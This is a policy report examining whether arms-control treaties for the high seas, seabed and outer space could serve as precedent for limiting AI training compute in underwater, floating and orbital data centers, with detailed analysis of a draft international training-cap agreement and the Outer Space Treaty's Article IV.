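# Arms control in the global commons as a precedent for limiting AI computing at sea and in orbit

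## Computing at sea and in orbit today

The global commons are the areas where no state has sovereignty that the others accept. They include the high seas, the deep seabed beyond any state's continental shelf, and outer space, where satellites orbit. The high seas begin where coastal states' rights over the water end, at most 200 nautical miles from shore. Antarctica is also part of the commons in practice, because its governing treaty froze the territorial claims of seven states.

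The major powers agreed on arms control treaties for three of these areas. The Antarctic Treaty (1959) banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent and opened every station there to inspection. The Outer Space Treaty (1967) banned nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and from celestial bodies. The Seabed Arms Control Treaty (1971) banned the same weapons from the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast.

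None of the three mentions computing, but they are relevant to AI because of a proposed training cap, an international rule that would forbid AI training runs above a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. The cap would have to apply to computing clusters everywhere, and companies have begun to put computers in the sea and in orbit, though only in tiny amounts so far.

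### At sea

Microsoft's Project Natick was the first to run servers on the seabed, with a single rack off California from August to December 2015 and then 864 servers in a steel cylinder off Orkney, Scotland, from June 2018 to July 2020. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, report that the Orkney servers failed at about one eighth the rate of comparable machines on land. Microsoft credited the dry nitrogen inside the vessel and the absence of people bumping into equipment. It dropped the project in 2024 without saying why. Kshetri, in *AI Companies Look to the Ocean*, reports that outside analysts guess the reasons were environmental permits and the wish to replace equipment faster than a sealed vessel allows.

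The Chinese company Highlander is the only company now running underwater data centers commercially. It began tests off Hainan in 2021, installed its first commercial module there in 2023, and added a second, with roughly 400 servers, in February 2025. The long-term target there is 100 modules. Its Shanghai facility, which is only partly under water, finished its first construction phase in October 2025 and entered operation in May 2026. It draws more than 95 percent of its power from an offshore wind farm. Two American startups, Subsea Cloud and NetworkOcean, have also announced underwater pods, but Teague and colleagues could find no independent confirmation that Subsea Cloud operates one, and NetworkOcean ran into trouble over missing permits for its test capsule in San Francisco Bay.

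Most of the newer marine projects float. A data center in shipping containers opened on a platform near Yokohama in 2025 for a test that runs until March 2027. The Singaporean company Keppel began building a four-story floating center in 2026 and plans to open it in 2028. Bureau Veritas' *Seatrium's Floating Data Center* describes a design by Seatrium, a Singapore shipyard group, for a barge moored to a jetty. Samsung Heavy Industries, the South Korean shipbuilder, reportedly aims to launch floating data centers in the second quarter of 2028 (Oladimeji, 2026).

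Nearly all of this hardware depends on the shore. A submarine cable carried power and data to the Natick cylinder, and cables do the same for Highlander's Hainan modules. Every underwater deployment so far sits in water no deeper than about 36 meters. These facilities therefore lie in waters that a coastal state controls, so a cap binding on that state would seem to cover them without new law for the commons. Most of the floating projects belong in the same group because their developers want harbors, jetties and coastal customers.

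The exception is Panthalassa, an American startup with the only marine project under way that would plausibly end up on the high seas. Its steel vessels need no anchor or cable because they make electricity from waves, steer themselves without an engine and send data by satellite. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2026 that the 170-foot Ocean 3 had reached its last stop before heading out to sea, with graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) on board. A first commercial model, Ocean 4, should follow in 2027. ITPro reports that the company plans to deploy its vessels far from shore and use them to answer queries.

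### In orbit

An orbital data center is one or more satellites built mainly to run computing workloads. Its attraction is the near-continuous sunlight available in an orbit that follows the line between day and night around the Earth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel in such an orbit yields three to five times the energy of the same panel at a good site on the ground.

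The hardware in orbit today is experimental. Starcloud, an American startup, launched the 60-kilogram Starcloud-1 in November 2025 with one NVIDIA H100, a standard AI chip, and trained a small model on it. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites as of May 2026 and had run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on them. Google announced its Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and launched a first test satellite on October 1, 2026. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* describes the satellite as the size of a refrigerator, with four of Google's own AI chips, together equivalent to about one server. The chips can run for about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool.

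On January 30, 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio frequencies, for authority to operate up to one million data center satellites. The FCC approved the constellation, now called Starmind, on November 25, 2026, over objections from Amazon's satellite business, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) records that SpaceX had asked to be exempt from the usual deployment deadlines. The FCC instead set generous deadlines, which Smith (2026) lists in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data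 centers* reports that SpaceX told investors it expects to start deploying as early as 2028. Smith also cites a list of nine companies with plans for orbital data centers, of which five are American and only SpaceX has an approval.

The working machines and the planned ones are far apart in power. The Starmind figures deserve some caution because they come from Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, which draws on trade press reports.

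| Project | Status | Power (MW) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natick, Orkney | Ran 2018 to 2020 | 0.24 | Teague and colleagues |
| Highlander, Hainan | Operating | Unclear | Teague and colleagues |
| Highlander, Shanghai | Operating since May 2026 | 2.3 (24 at full build) | Teague and colleagues |
| Seatrium barge | Design | 30 | Bureau Veritas |
| Panthalassa Ocean 3 | About to go to sea, December 2026 | 0.03 | The Jerusalem Post |
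| Panthalassa Ocean 4 | Planned for 2027 | 0.2 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Starcloud-1 | Launched November 2025 | Under 0.001 for its one chip | Arithmetic from Teague and colleagues |
| Starmind, one satellite | 2028 at the earliest | 0.175 on average | Live Trading News |
| Starmind, one million satellites | Due by November 2040 | 175,000 | Live Trading News |

The largest data centers under construction on land will draw about 1,000 MW. Shanghai's underwater data center uses 2.3 MW, about one four-hundredth as much, and no other underwater or orbital facility is known to use more today.

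### Why training is harder there than answering queries

Any machine that holds a copy of a finished model can do inference, the engineers' term for answering a user's query, on its own. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on a single model. They have to combine their corrections to the model at every step before any of them can continue, so one dead chip or slow link can delay the rest.

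In 2024, Meta published the most detailed public record of how often large training runs are interrupted, using data from its largest Llama 3 model. The run used 16,384 H100 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop roughly every half hour. On land, a technician replaces the part and the run resumes from its last saved state. Many of the repairs are trivial, such as reseating an optical connector or wiping dust off a fiber. In a sealed pod on the seabed, even these repairs must wait until a ship lifts the whole pod, and in orbit they can't be made at all.

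Forethought calculates that an orbital data center would lose 38 percent of its computing power in five years if about 9 percent of its chips failed each year, a rate based on Meta's record (0.91 to the fifth power is 0.62). The solar panels and radiators serving the failed chips would also be wasted. The actual failure rate in orbit could be higher or lower, since radiation and temperature swings cause additional failures, while the absence of dust and humidity prevents some.

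Natick's low failure rate is weak evidence that AI clusters would be reliable on the seabed. The Orkney cylinder held ordinary processors and no GPUs, and a nitrogen atmosphere does not help the optical connections that cause the worst trouble in AI clusters. Teague and colleagues considered a training run on 100,000 H100s under water. It would need 150 to 200 MW, which existing submarine power cables can easily deliver, and seawater would cool the chips. The main difficulty is maintenance. A rich state could get around it by installing large numbers of spare chips and links, but this would take a lot of money and time, and they think a state would do it only to hide the cluster. Even then, they expect a cheater to prefer a site underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory.

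Training across satellites is also limited by the links between them. Commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers, which Forethought estimates is orders of magnitude less than a training cluster needs. Live Trading News estimates that a Starmind satellite would hold about 70 GPUs of NVIDIA's Rubin generation, so a training run on 100,000 of these GPUs would need more than 1,400 satellites. Google proposes flying satellites in tight formation, perhaps a few hundred meters apart, where each pair of transceivers might carry 1 to 2 terabits per second, but the satellites would have to hold that formation without colliding. Starcloud plans instead to dock modules of about 40 MW to a common spine and connect them physically, which would require assembly in space on a scale nobody has attempted. Starcloud-1 trained its model on a single chip, which needed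 no links to other satellites, so that run is little evidence of whether these approaches would work.

NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, names training, not inference, as the most likely early use, because training runs in batches and tolerates the delay in signals to and from the ground. But tolerating that delay does not help with the harder constraint, which is the traffic among satellites. Forethought's order, with inference first, therefore looks more likely for large training runs, though it may not hold for small ones that fit inside a single satellite.

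### What it would cost

Forethought's case depends on the price of launching a kilogram into orbit, now about $1,500. At about $250, solar power in orbit would cost the same as round-the-clock solar power from an off-grid plant on Earth. At about $100, the whole data center would cost the same as one on Earth. At $50, power in orbit would be cheaper than any source now available on the ground. Reaching these prices depends on Starship, the large rocket that SpaceX is developing. By the same estimates, each rocket would have to fly about ten times to bring the price down to $100, and about 25 times to bring it down to $50.

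Using a cost model by Andrew McCalip, the NSDPI report estimates a much higher cost for computing in orbit than Forethought does. A 1,000 MW center would cost $135.6 billion over five years in orbit and $16.6 billion on the ground, excluding chips in both cases. Forethought's totals include $25.6 billion of chips and other computing hardware. Without that hardware, its grid-connected center on land costs $12 billion, not far from McCalip's figure, while its orbital center costs $22.6 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram and $9.4 billion at $100.

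Much of that gap comes from the inputs. In his headline case, McCalip assumes a launch price of $1,600 per kilogram, close to today's, and satellites like the current Starlink models, in sunlight only 60 percent of the time. Cheap launch alone would not close the gap. At $1 per kilogram, his orbital center would still cost $58.9 billion because the satellites themselves are expensive. His estimate falls to $15.4 billion with launch at $30 per kilogram and lighter, cheaper satellites. Forethought's claim that the economics depend almost entirely on Starship therefore assumes considerable progress in satellite manufacturing.

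Cooling also divides the two camps, since a satellite can shed heat only by radiating it away. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, cites a calculation that a single center would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators and sees "no clear technical proof of concept". Forethought expects radiators to make up only 2 to 5 percent of total cost, but concedes that nobody has flown radiators with the required performance at that scale. Google's 15-minute limit reflects how early the engineering is, though a small test craft cannot establish what a purpose-built one could do. Mass is also a problem. Vale, in *What if AI data centres were put in space?*, a briefing for the European Parliament, puts a 1,000 MW center at over 10,000 tons, more than three times the total mass launched in 2025.

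Forethought forecasts that orbital data centers will probably not provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, unless an AI breakthrough transforms the economy, but that they could account for much or even most new construction during the 2030s. In its slow scenario, about 4,000 MW is launched during 2031. In its fast scenario, as much as 100,000 MW is running by the end of 2030. The fast scenario requires more than 10,000 launches in a year, while US regulators' site approvals currently allow Starship 145. Competitors' rockets are several years behind, so for now cheap computing in orbit depends on one company, SpaceX, and on licenses from one government. Since buying xAI, SpaceX also develops frontier AI models.

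## What a proposed cap on AI training would forbid, and whom it would bind

So far, a training cap has only been proposed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements that work by controlling hardware in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, drafted one of them article by article, like a treaty, and published it in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present this draft as an illustration in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and concede that there is no political will to adopt it.

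The United States and China would lead the agreement. At first, they would be the only members of its Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring and propose changes to the limits.

### The thresholds

The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP in total and require advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no approval. A lower ceiling of 10^23 would apply to post-training, the further training of a finished model, because many existing models exceed 10^24 and developers have released some for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models as of mid-2025, and people could continue to use them.

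The proposed cap is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

For a run in the middle band, the developer must hand over all training code, give the Technical Body supervised access to the data, and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must also approve the run in writing, and Article IV requires them to be "physically present at the training facility". Inspectors can't be present at a facility in orbit, so the article as worded rules out even a medium-sized training run there.

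A second rule, in Article V, limits hardware by confining every covered chip cluster to a facility that its government has declared to the Technical Body. A covered chip cluster is any linked set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more than their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. The rule applies whatever the chips are doing. The draft allows existing models to answer queries, but a Panthalassa vessel using a covered cluster to do so would still have to be a declared facility.

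Miotti and Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* also has two thresholds, with regulation above the lower and prohibition above the higher, but it prohibits possessing and using a model as well as developing it. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so on a literal reading the 16-bit and 8-bit operations used in much AI training would not count. The MIRI draft agreement avoids this problem by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

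### How fast a small cluster reaches the limit

Under the two rules, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100 chips could easily reach the lower training threshold of 10^22 FLOP but would need impractically long to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at 8-bit precision (FP8). In practice, a training run might use half of the chip's FP8 capacity, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, so each chip would deliver about 989 trillion operations per second. Sixteen chips would together deliver about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in about 632,000 seconds (7.3 days) and 10^24 in about two years.

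The same calculation works for the machines at sea and in orbit. Live Trading News estimates about 70 Rubin GPUs per Starmind satellite, which is at least 70 H100-equivalents because Rubin is a newer and faster generation. For Panthalassa's vessels, dividing a vessel's power by 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip gives a rough estimate of its capacity in H100s. That range is based on the power requirement Teague and colleagues give for a large H100 cluster.

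| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | 1 | 117 days | 32 years |
| Largest cluster allowed outside declared facilities | 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| One Starmind satellite (planned) | At least 70 | 1.7 days or less | 167 days or less |
| Panthalassa Ocean 4 (planned) | 100 to 133 | About 1 day | 88 to 117 days |
| Data center with 1,000 H100s | 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
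| Data center with 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |

Panthalassa's Ocean 3, with 30 kilowatts, could power 15 to 20 H100s, which puts it right at the limit for a covered chip cluster. A single Starmind satellite would be a covered cluster. If it could cool its chips continuously, it could also complete a banned training run in less than six months, so the slow links between satellites would not matter for a run of this size.

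### When separate satellites count together

Smaller satellites might each stay under 16 H100-equivalents. The draft would add them together only if they formed a networked cluster, meaning that their chips are "physically co-located", have more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between separate machines, or are "networked to perform workloads together". Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary owners would not exceed it by accident.

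Current laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, so some are slower than the draft's bandwidth limit and some are faster. One link above the limit is enough to join two satellites into a cluster. Slower links can be enough too, because the draft defines bandwidth as a sum, without specifying whether to add up the links of one satellite or of the whole network. If it means the whole network, 26 links of 1 gigabit per second each would exceed the limit. Google's proposed formations would exceed it on either reading, since a single link might be 40 to 80 times as fast as the limit.

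Two satellites with ten H100-equivalents each and a 10-gigabit link between them count as two small clusters if each answers its own users' queries, and nobody needs to declare them. If the operator upgrades the link to 40 gigabits or splits one training run across both satellites, they become one cluster of 20 H100-equivalents and the rule applies.

The third test is the broadest and the least clear. A training run split across machines is plainly a joint workload. It is harder to classify a constellation that passes each query to whichever satellite has spare capacity, because every query still runs on one machine. If that counts as working together, almost any computing constellation with more than 16 H100-equivalents in total would be a covered chip cluster, however slow its links.

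The test is broad for good reason. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that separate groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, and that anyone cheating on an agreement would have a motive to train this way. Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research into decentralized training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. Research on training across loosely linked satellites could well fall under it.

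### Whose clusters the rules cover

The draft binds states, and it binds companies only through them. Its reach therefore depends on the meaning of "jurisdiction", a state's legal authority over people, things and places. None of the 20 definitions in Article II explains the term.

In Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence "by any means", and sets no geographical limit on that promise. Each party must also prevent anyone else from developing it "within their borders and jurisdictions". The high seas and outer space lie within no state's borders, so a party's duty to stop others there depends on whether it has jurisdiction.

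Article IV forbids a party from letting "any entity within its jurisdiction" conduct a banned training run. This wording covers whoever trains the model, wherever the computer is. SpaceX and Panthalassa are American companies, so the United States would have to stop them from training above the cap in orbit or in mid-ocean, just as it would in Texas.

Article V, by contrast, requires each party to declare the covered chip clusters "within their jurisdiction", so it covers only hardware that is legally under a party's jurisdiction. For a satellite or a drifting vessel, that depends on space law and the law of the sea, mainly on where the owner has registered it. If a company and its vessel both belong to a state outside the agreement, neither article obliges anyone to act.

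For that case the draft relies on controlling the chip supply. Under Article VI, the Technical Body tracks each new AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared cluster, and any sale or transfer to non-party states or "entities outside a Party State" is presumptively denied. That phrase refers to who receives the chips, so a seasteading company based in no party state would be refused them, but SpaceX would not be an outside entity when it loaded chips onto its own satellites. SpaceX would still need permission, because Article V requires 14 days' notice and approval for any planned transfer of AI chips and lets inspectors watch. A launch would presumably count as a transfer, and it is an inspector's last chance to handle the hardware.

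Miotti and Wasil propose a general obligation to prohibit "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" above their higher threshold, without specifying where it applies. A state can still enforce the obligation only where it has authority, so omitting a location may make little practical difference. But a party could not argue that a cluster outside all national borders was exempt.

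A third approach ties the limit to the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would either keep large clusters out of unauthorized hands or build the limit into how the clusters operate. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its tools include licenses in the chips' firmware. A chip with such a license would still be restricted in orbit, but this would not help with chips already in use. These tools do not settle how far a cap would legally reach, and Koopmanschap and Barten expressly exclude legal and sovereignty problems from their comparison.

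### The access rule

Article V also requires declared facilities to be "accessible to physical inspection", which "may include, for instance," inspectors being able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The 12-hour limit is only an example, but if negotiators made it binding, it would rule out most orbital and open-ocean clusters without mentioning orbit or the sea. This is an inference from the wording, since Scher and colleagues do not discuss such clusters.

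No inspector could board a satellite within 12 hours of leaving an airport. At sea, access would depend on distance. A boat traveling at 20 knots covers 240 nautical miles in 12 hours, not much more than the 200 at which the high seas begin, and a helicopter could extend that range a little. Inspectors could easily reach the floating data centers planned for harbors and jetties in time, but not the vessels that Panthalassa deploys far from shore. Underwater data centers near the coast are a borderline case, because inspectors could reach the site quickly but could not see the chips until a ship had lifted the sealed pod.

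Only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents would face this test, so a satellite like Starcloud-1 would remain legal. For larger clusters, the access rule would amount to a placement ban, which forbids putting certain objects in certain places regardless of what is allowed elsewhere. The three commons treaties contain placement bans. The FLOP limit is an activity ban, which forbids doing something in every place it covers. The draft would therefore combine both kinds of ban, although it describes the placement ban as a condition for inspections.

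Other provisions of the draft, besides the 12-hour example, would also be hard to meet in orbit. Article V forbids parties to house AI chips in so many locations that monitoring all of them becomes infeasible, and it lets the Technical Body demand consolidation into fewer. A constellation of a million satellites would be hard to justify under that clause. Article VII requires continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters, and requires the hardware to be switched off if the available methods give too little assurance. Disposal would also be difficult because old satellites commonly burn up in the atmosphere, while the draft forbids destroying chips without oversight and counts broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction.

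An orbital operator's best hope under the draft is better technology for monitoring and controlling chips remotely. Scher and colleagues expect that secure mechanisms for this will take two to five years to develop, and that chips with them might not need to be in central facilities. Negotiators who believed this could require such chips in place of the current access rule, which depends on people being able to reach the machines.

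### Inspections, disputes and force

Articles X to XII, which govern what happens when one party suspects a violation, do not mention the sea or outer space. The draft's binding text mentions satellites only once, in a list of sensors that states may use to check on each other. The commentary cites the Outer Space Treaty twice, but only for its rules on amendment and withdrawal.

Article X lets parties gather intelligence with their own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. Parties must not interfere with each other's sensors or deliberately conceal anything from them. Another state could argue that putting a cluster on the seabed is deliberate concealment, although the operator could reply that it was put there for cooling. The article also protects whistleblowers and obliges parties to offer them asylum or humanitarian protection.

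A party can then request a challenge inspection, an on-site visit to a place where it suspects a violation. The Executive Council must approve the visit by consensus, so the United States and China could each block one, apparently even at their own sites. After approval, access "must be granted by the nation in which the site is present" within 24 hours. A site on the high seas or in orbit is not in any nation, so this wording does not require anyone to grant access.

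The gap would be easy to close. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and their commentary quotes its wording, which covers facilities "in the territory or in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of a party. Their own article omits the second half of that phrase. Adding it would extend the duty to ships and satellites that a party controls, though inspectors would still face the practical problem of reaching them.

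Under Article XI, a party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then demand more monitoring, require the party to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII permits Protective Actions, including the seizure of covered chip clusters, against any state "or other actor". Article XII has no geographic limit, so a party might be entitled to seize a cluster in the global commons even though nobody has a duty to let inspectors into it.

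### The dispute over counting FLOP

A FLOP limit restricts the computation used to train a model, although the danger comes from the finished model's capabilities. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that limiting capabilities directly would be preferable. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, and waiting until afterward may be too late. FLOP can be estimated in advance, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips.

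The most serious objection is that the same amount of computation produces more capability every year. The draft's commentary cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match today's run of 10^24 after a little over four years, and developers could train models as capable as those now banned without anyone's approval. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

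Scher and colleagues propose two ways to keep the cap effective as training becomes more efficient. The Technical Body can lower the thresholds, and Article VIII bans research that makes training more efficient. The cap on FLOP therefore holds only as long as the research ban does, and that ban is harder to verify because a few researchers with ordinary computers can make progress on algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that if such progress continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centers would no longer be enough.

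*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, records another dispute, over whether thresholds should count only the FLOP used in initial training or also those used to improve a model later and to answer queries. The MIRI draft agreement has a separate limit for post-training but none for answering queries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there are early signs that models become more capable when they compute for longer while answering, and that controlling this would take more invasive measures. This weakness matters particularly in the commons, where most of the planned clusters are meant to answer queries.

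Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI calls its choice of limit a gamble and defends it by comparing the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. That comparison supports caution but not any particular figure. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even perfect proof that a run stayed below a limit would not establish whether the limit addresses the danger.

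Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce. MIRI admits that a 10^26 FLOP training run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000, and that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably, but it gave the difficulty of enforcement little weight. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as thresholds fall, locating hidden clusters is the first part of enforcement to fail, before tracking new chips and supervising known facilities.

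The commons also matter more if the cap is lower. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a Starmind satellite with 70 H100-equivalents would need about 46 years to exceed it, or more than four and a half years if each of its chips did the work of ten H100s. Exceeding the cap in a reasonable time would take many satellites training together, and the links between them are still too slow for that. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a single satellite could exceed it in about five and a half months.

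## The Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty would be the closest existing model for an agreement to keep large AI clusters out of orbit. It is mainly a ban on placement, since it lets states own nuclear weapons but forbids them to keep any in space.

### What Article IV forbids

In the first paragraph, the parties promise not to put in Earth orbit "any objects carrying nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction". They also promise not to install such weapons on celestial bodies, such as the Moon, or station them in outer space "in any other manner". This last clause covers everywhere else in space, including orbits around the Sun.

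All three clauses ban putting a weapon in space. A state can design and build a nuclear-armed satellite and keep it in a hangar next to the launch pad, and it breaches Article IV only when the satellite reaches orbit.

The second paragraph is stricter, but it applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, installations, fortifications and maneuvers there, and tests of any type of weapon. Soldiers may do scientific research or other peaceful work, and states may bring whatever equipment peaceful exploration requires.

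This stricter rule does not cover orbits. It names only the Moon and other celestial bodies, whereas the treaty usually refers to "outer space, including the moon and other celestial bodies". States may therefore operate military satellites and put conventional weapons in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* adds that ballistic missiles may carry nuclear warheads through space on the way to their targets.

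States have not acted as if the treaty bans all weapons in space, although the same guide mentions analysts who think its repeated references to peaceful purposes could have that effect. The United States acknowledged in 2026 that it had deployed weapons in orbit. According to The Straits Times' *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences* (2026), Russia's Foreign Ministry replied that this threatened long-term stability in space. In 2024, Russia and China asked the Security Council to call for a ban on all weapons in space, which suggests they don't think one already exists.

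Parties to an AI agreement could similarly undertake not to place in orbit any object carrying a covered chip cluster. The treaty's wording would be easy to copy, but this ban would require parties to give up more, because nuclear warheads have no civilian use in orbit, while companies already want to sell computing there.

### How the ban came about

Around 1960, the Soviet Union was willing to keep weapons out of space only if the United States also gave up its missile bases abroad. Western governments refused. The Soviet Union dropped that condition after the two countries agreed on a partial nuclear test ban in the summer of 1963. That September, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and the United States said it had no intention of putting any there.

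The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament*, without a vote on October 17, 1963. The resolution welcomed both statements and called on all states to refrain from the three acts that Article IV now forbids. The treaty's drafters copied this request almost word for word but made it a binding promise.

The treaty's drafters left out a second request, that states refrain from "causing, encouraging or in any way participating in" such acts. A clause like this could be important for AI, because without it a party might sell a launch to a state outside the agreement. The Outer Space Treaty partly addresses this in Articles VI to VIII, on responsibility, liability and registration.

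Both superpowers submitted draft treaties in June 1966. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, but the United States accepted the Soviet draft's wider scope, which covered all of outer space. One of the last disputes was over access to installations on the Moon. The treaty opened for signature on January 27, 1967. Defense Daily records that the US Senate consented unanimously on April 25 and that the treaty entered into force on October 10.

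### Why nobody may inspect a satellite

The Outer Space Treaty has one inspection right, in Article XII, which opens all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles "on the moon and other celestial bodies" to representatives of other parties. Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that both sides can consult, keep everyone safe and avoid disrupting the facility's work. The Arms Control Association's *Outer Space Treaty* is therefore nearly right in saying that there are "no measures for compliance".

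The right applies "on a basis of reciprocity", so a state that refuses visits presumably can't insist on visiting others. No state has yet visited another's facility under this right.

Article XII does not apply to objects in orbit, where the nuclear ban matters most. No other article fills the gap:

- Article IX requires a state to consult others before an activity that it believes could harmfully interfere with their peaceful use of space. Another state that expects such interference may request a consultation. The article sets no deadline and names nobody to decide the dispute.
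- Article X lets a state ask to observe the flight of another's space objects, but the two must agree on the conditions.
- Article XI asks states to publish the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable".

Article IX would be of little use against a forbidden training run, because a satellite that trains a model doesn't interfere with its neighbors any more than one that answers queries. A state could complain that a huge constellation was crowding an orbit, but the complaint would be about the number of satellites, not what they compute.

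The treaty doesn't provide for inspections before launch either, although that is when inspectors could most easily reach a payload. The American government knew about the lack of verification when it supported the 1963 resolution, and judged that its tracking stations could detect launches and objects in orbit. But tracking mostly shows where an object is and how it moves, and establishing what it carries requires other evidence.

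### The Soviet fractional orbital system

The first test of Article IV was the Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system. A rocket would put a warhead into low orbit, and a braking engine would bring it down on its target before it had gone once around the Earth. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs in a high arc, where radar can see it from far away. The Soviet system's warhead could approach the United States from the south, while American warning radars mostly faced north.

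US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara revealed the program on November 3, 1967, twenty-four days after the treaty entered into force. He said it did not violate the treaty because the warhead would not complete an orbit. The test flights also carried no nuclear weapons, as far as anyone knows.

McNamara's reading is open to challenge. Article IV forbids placing a nuclear weapon "in orbit" and does not say that the weapon must complete a full circuit. If the braking engine had failed, the warhead would have kept circling, so it was physically in orbit. A defender of the system could reply that the warhead only passed through space on its way to a target, as any ballistic missile's does. The treaty does not define an orbit, and it created no body to settle the question.

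Even under the stricter reading, the Soviet Union could lawfully keep the missiles in silos, and did so from 1969. It would have broken the ban only by launching one with a live warhead, which in practice would have meant starting a nuclear war.

The two governments closed this loophole in the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) of 1979. The treaty banned developing, testing or deploying systems for placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and expressly included fractional orbital missiles. The United States never ratified SALT II, but the Soviet Union had retired its 18 launchers by 1983. China was never a party, and American officials say it tested a similar system in 2021. China described the flight as a routine spacecraft test.

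An AI agreement that relied on a placement ban could run into the same two problems. Operators could design satellites to fall just below the threshold for a covered chip cluster. A state could also build a complete constellation on the ground and launch it only when it was ready to leave the agreement. The MIRI draft agreement deals better with the second problem because it controls chips from the factory onward.

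### The alleged Russian nuclear satellite

The United States alleges that Russia is developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon and could destroy other satellites by detonating it in space. Unlike the Soviet missile, such a satellite would stay in orbit, so launching it with the weapon on board would plainly violate Article IV. The News International's *Russia’s nuclear satellite threat* (2026) incorrectly describes developing the satellite as a violation, since Article IV does not prohibit building one.

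In April 2024, the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the ban. Their draft resolution would have affirmed every party's duty to comply with the treaty, including Article IV, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever Resolution on Arms Race*. More than 60 states co-sponsored it, according to the United Nations' *‘Outer Space Should Never Be an Arena for Militarization’*.

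Russia first proposed an amendment, supported by China, calling for a ban on all weapons in space. Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024) explains that the Council's rules require a vote on amendments before the main text. Seven members voted for the amendment, seven against and one abstained, so it fell short of the nine votes it needed. The Council then voted on the draft itself on April 24. Thirteen members voted in favor and China abstained, but Russia, a permanent member, vetoed it.

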